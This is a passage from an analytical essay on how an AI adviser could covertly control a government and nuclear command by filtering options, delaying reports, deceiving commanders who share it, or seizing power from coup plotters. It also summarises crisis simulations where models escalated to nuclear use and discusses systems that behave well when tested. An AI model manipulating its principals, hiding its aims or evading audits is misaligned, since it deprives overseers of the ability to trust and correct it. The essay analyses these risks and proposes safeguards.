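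The system could control the president's decisions without lying to her. If it showed her only three of ten possible courses of action, she could choose freely among those three, but the system would already have ruled out the other seven. It could also hold back a report until it was too late to act. Like Atahualpa's captors, an AI that wanted time might only need the government not to act, in the AI's case for a few weeks.

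### Why the usual triggers would not fire

States built their emergency measures to wait for particular events, and almost none of those events happens in this case.

| Measure | What it waits for | What happens instead |
|---|---|---|
| Succession law | A vacancy or a declared inability | The president is alive and at work |
| Britain's letters | Signs of a nuclear attack, or silence from the navy | The navy keeps broadcasting |
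| Perimeter | The leaders' advance command, nuclear explosions and lost contact | Nothing explodes, and headquarters still answers |
| Eisenhower's instructions | A major attack that leaves no chance to consult the president | There is no attack, and she picks up the telephone |
| Iran's provincial commands | Loss of contact with the capital | The capital keeps sending orders |

The Twenty-Fifth Amendment gives the most latitude, since the vice president and a majority of the Cabinet could decide that a president who sees only what a corrupted system shows her is unable to serve. But they would first have to discover the problem, and the same system might be preparing their briefings. The president could then declare in writing that she was able to serve, and she would sincerely believe it. Congress would need a two-thirds vote in each house to keep her from power, based on technical evidence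 about software that few members could judge for themselves.

Removing the president might achieve little even if it succeeded, because the vice president would inherit the same staff and software. American pressure on Venezuela moved from Maduro to Rodríguez as soon as she took over. An AI that controlled the paperwork would not need to make a new threat to the successor.

North Korea's 2022 law is the exception, because a threat to the command system is itself the trigger for firing. Officials who discovered an intruder in that system and blamed the United States could conclude that the law required them to fire. Firing would be a grossly disproportionate response to a software intrusion, and the United States might not be responsible for it.

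Authentication doesn't help either, because the order did come from the leader. Reading an order back to her before anyone carries it out would catch a system that altered the text after she signed it, but not one that misled her beforehand.

### Devolved commands that share an adviser

Devolved command looks more promising, because a general with his own staff and sources may notice that the centre's orders don't fit the facts. He probably could not use his emergency authority while still in contact with the capital, but he could ask questions or delay carrying out the orders.

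How much devolved command helps depends on where the commands get their information. Suppose, for illustration, that a country has 31 commands and each has a 10% chance of noticing that an AI controls the centre. If they notice independently of one another, there is a 96% chance that at least one does. If they all rely on the same AI system for their reports, so that it deceives either all of them or none, the chance falls to 10%.

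Forethought describes a military coup in which most personnel use the same AI adviser because it is better than the others available. A few senior officers break into it and make it tell everyone at once that a coup has broad support and has already succeeded. Nobody resists, because nobody wants to be alone on the losing side. A false message from a shared adviser could therefore have an effect similar to that of the true broadcasts from Hitler's headquarters in 1944.

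The centre can also take back devolved authority. If regional commanders were in an AI's way, it could show the president evidence that they were disloyal and draft an order withdrawing their powers. The order would be lawful, and she might have good reasons of her own for wanting it.

### Fewer people who can refuse

Forethought's central argument is that even a dictator depends on soldiers, officials and workers, whose reluctance to carry out illegal orders has limited what rulers can do. If AI systems that obey one person replace them, that limit disappears. A head of state could plausibly justify asking for such obedience, since he is usually the lawful commander of the armed forces. Forethought expects competition between armed forces to drive automation, and a crisis to weaken scrutiny of it. A plotter would not need to automate the whole military, because past coups have succeeded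 with a few battalions when everyone else did not intervene.

Suppose, for illustration, that an unlawful order has to pass through ten people, each of whom independently refuses with probability 0.2. The order gets through with probability 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. If software that always complies replaces eight of them, only two people can still refuse, and the probability rises to 0.8², or 64%.

The replacements might be able to refuse as well. But eight copies of one model, given the same order and information, would tend to give the same answer, so they would count as roughly one refuser. If that one refuses with probability 0.2, the order gets through 51% of the time. To bring the chance back to 11%, the shared model would have to refuse about 83% of unlawful orders. A well-trained model might manage that, and might even do better than frightened officers. But the state would then depend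 on one piece of training, and anyone who corrupted it would stop all eight copies from refusing.

A plotter could also leave all ten people in their jobs and give them false information. If that information makes the order look lawful and cuts each person's chance of refusing from 20% to 2%, the order gets through 82% of the time. In this example, misleading all ten works better than replacing eight.

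The most dramatic scenarios in *AI-Enabled Coups* assume technology that does not yet exist, such as robots that can fully replace soldiers. Misleading officers requires only that they rely on an AI adviser and that someone or something controls its advice.

The person who starts such a coup might not keep control of it. Forethought notes that plotters could unknowingly use AI systems with hidden aims of their own. The systems would help the coup succeed and later take power from the plotters. By then the plotters would have removed most of the humans who could have stopped the systems.

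### How far AI has entered nuclear command

There is no public evidence that any state lets an AI system authorise the use of nuclear weapons. AI is entering earlier stages of decision-making, as with the Pentagon's plan for combining data. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) write in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* that language models are becoming part of defence and national-security work and may shape the assessments and options that reach decision-makers, even if people keep the final decision.

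Much of the older American nuclear equipment is offline, and software can't open a launch crew's safe or turn its keys. Many people would therefore say that an AI could not seize a nuclear arsenal. This is a convincing argument that an AI could not launch missiles by itself, though it will weaken as armed forces replace old equipment with networked systems.

Isolation is a much less convincing defence against an AI that works through the president. A missile crew turns its keys when a valid order arrives, whatever led the president to give it. Isolation also doesn't help if an AI persuades the president that a real warning is false, because the crews will correctly keep their safes locked when no order comes. And most of what a government does has nothing to do with missiles. Police deployments, emergency decrees and appointments pass through ordinary office computers.

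### What the crisis simulations found

Two studies from 2026 suggest how AI advisers might behave in a nuclear crisis. In *AI Arms and Influence*, a King's College London study, Payne (2026) had three commercial models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) play the leaders of two invented nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

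On every turn, each side assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intended action and then chose an action, which could differ from the announced one. The 30 options, described in words, ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Sometimes a random accident made an action more violent than the model had chosen, and only that model knew it was an accident.

In 95% of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons. The models never chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when they were losing. All-out nuclear war happened three times, once because Gemini chose it. The study's main text attributes the other two to accidents that pushed GPT-5.2's already extreme choices to the top of the scale, although some footnotes describe them as choices.

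GPT-5.2's change in behaviour under a deadline is the most worrying result for anyone considering such a model as an adviser. In games without a deadline, it rarely used nuclear weapons and lost every match against the other models. With a deadline, it used them in every game and won 75% of its matches. A defence ministry that had tested it only without a deadline would have thought it cautious, but a real missile attack would come with one.

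The rules of the game explain some of this. The side that took the more violent action gained territory, and a side that gained enough territory won, so a model that made concessions was playing badly. The games with deadlines also had different storylines, and Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the storylines. Twenty-one games are too few for precise estimates, and newer models may behave differently.

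Jensen and colleagues asked more models a simpler question and found more restraint. They wrote 151 scenarios, varied the country and the wording to produce 9,514 prompts, and put each prompt to eight models five times, which gave about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, the models could choose not to escalate, or to threaten or use conventional or nuclear force. Every model chose to use nuclear force in less than 2% of its answers, but the models chose to threaten it in 8% to 22%. They recommended a nuclear option 31% of the time when advising North Korea and 10% of the time when advising the United States.

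The difference between the studies probably comes mostly from their design. Jensen and colleagues asked single multiple-choice questions with no opponent and nothing to win, which left out most of what diplomats do, and they had no answers from human experts for comparison. But they did find that the models often changed their answers between runs. All five runs agreed on only 43% of the escalation prompts, and on 24% of them the same model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others.

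Neither study tested whether an AI would try to control the government it served, but the instability would make a disloyal AI adviser harder to detect. Suppose an honest system recommends a nuclear threat in 20% of crises and a corrupted one in 30% (invented figures). An auditor would need to see about 140 comparable recommendations for an 80% chance of telling them apart by the usual statistical standard. A president may face two or three such crises in a term. The auditor could instead run thousands of laboratory tests, but a system with a secret loyalty might behave well whenever it recognised a test.

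### Proposed remedies

Forethought recommends training AI systems to follow the law even when a commander orders otherwise. Following the law would have been fairly easy in Seoul in 2024, since no reading of the constitution let the president stop the Assembly from voting. It would have been very hard in Caracas on 3 January 2026, because the system would have had to decide whether its commander-in-chief was Maduro, Rodríguez or the opposition's candidate, and the high court did not rule until late that evening.

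Forethought admits that it is unclear how AI should interpret the law when the authorities disagree, and that a military leader could use AI to write justifications that persuade the system. Commanders may also object to machines that can refuse orders. A lawful refusal and a disloyal one can look the same from outside, so permission to refuse would give a system with hidden aims an excuse to disobey. But a system that obeys every order from its lawful commander offers no protection if that commander is staging the coup.

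Another proposal is to use AI from several independent suppliers, so that one corrupted system can't deceive everyone. This addresses the problem of 31 commands sharing one adviser. It works only if the systems are independent, and Forethought warns that most military systems could end up with the same weaknesses if one company's AI designed them. Officers may also gradually come to rely on whichever product is best.

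Honest systems also disagree. Jensen and colleagues compared every pair of their eight models on the escalation scenarios and found significant differences in 27 of the 28 pairs. An alarm triggered by disagreement between two advisers would go off constantly, and people would learn to ignore it. Comparison would probably work better for questions of fact, such as whether a radar station has reported a launch, than for questions about what to do.

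Forethought also wants to divide control, so that no single person can direct enough military AI to stage a coup. Large operations might need approval from several senior officials, perhaps with a veto for judges. Each extra approval makes a coup harder but also slows a legitimate response, which is another case of the always/never dilemma. Extra approvals also give little protection if all the officials read the same AI summary before deciding.

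Governments could keep people in the steps that carry out an order, which preserves some chance that someone will refuse. This is the easiest of these measures to explain and inspect, but it is more expensive and slower than automation, and a government that thinks its rivals are automating will be reluctant to accept this. The people also need permission to ask questions, as the South Korean colonel did about the helicopters. Someone who approved every request that a computer marked as valid would have let them through.

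A leader who is planning a coup could try to abolish any of these rules beforehand. Forethought answers that he can't change a supplier's contract terms on his own, and that many people who might seize power would do so only if an easy opportunity came up. This is a reasonable answer for human plotters, but it is less reassuring for an AI with its own aims, which might help to draft the rules.

### Promises of human control

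Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima on 16 November 2024 and affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement did not define human control or provide any way to check it. Jensen and colleagues count seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all but North Korea and Israel, as having made a similar commitment in some form.

In December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted Resolution 80/23, which concerns the risks of AI throughout nuclear command, control and communications, not only in the final decision to use nuclear weapons. More than 110 states voted for it, more than 40 abstained, and fewer than ten voted against, including the United States and Russia, which have the largest arsenals. A government that voted against it may still want humans to decide on nuclear war but object to outside rules for its most secret systems. General Assembly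 resolutions don't bind states.

On 19 November 2026 Donald Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin issued a joint declaration in Shenzhen. They repeated that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no date, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*. The terms reported there do not mention AI, nor do those reported by the Turkish newspaper Daily Sabah, which include pledges on fuel supplies, UN reform and international courts. AI came up only afterwards, when Trump told NBC that he and Xi had agreed that having guardrails was good. Putin said nobody would be forced to comply with the declaration.

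These pledges are worth having because they rule out, at least on paper, a machine that launches on its own authority, and because a government that broke its promise would have to hide the breach or explain it. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) argues that states now have to turn this broad political principle into operational safeguards. The president at her desk shows why, since she makes every decision herself and her government would therefore be keeping the Lima promise even if an AI controlled the centre.

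### When an AI supplies the picture

Requiring a human decision protects best against a large, sudden lie. If a system told the president during a period of calm that Russian missiles were on their way, her officers would ask why Russia would attack, radar operators would report no missiles, and allied governments would question the claim. To fabricate a war, an AI would have to deceive many people who had their own sources of information, or wait for a real crisis that made the lie plausible.

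She has much less protection against small distortions that add up. A system could describe one rival's intentions a little more darkly each week, or regularly put the cautious option last, without making any claim that an officer could disprove. After a year she might sincerely defend views that she would not have reached on her own. Human advisers also slant their advice, but they compete with each other, leave their jobs and talk to journalists. One AI system, by contrast, could brief the president, the ministers who advise her and the officers who carry out her orders.

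Whether her decision protects anyone therefore depends on what she can learn without the system. Direct lines to the radar and satellite stations, like those that exposed the false attack warning of 1979, would help. A government could also have some staff work from original reports and practise decisions with the AI switched off. All of this takes time, and leaders' lack of time in a crisis is one of the main reasons for using AI.

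Decisions taken in calm conditions are easier to protect, but the protection is incomplete. Software cannot alter Britain's handwritten letters of last resort, for example, but an AI could influence their content if officials used it to prepare the briefing that a prime minister receives before writing them.
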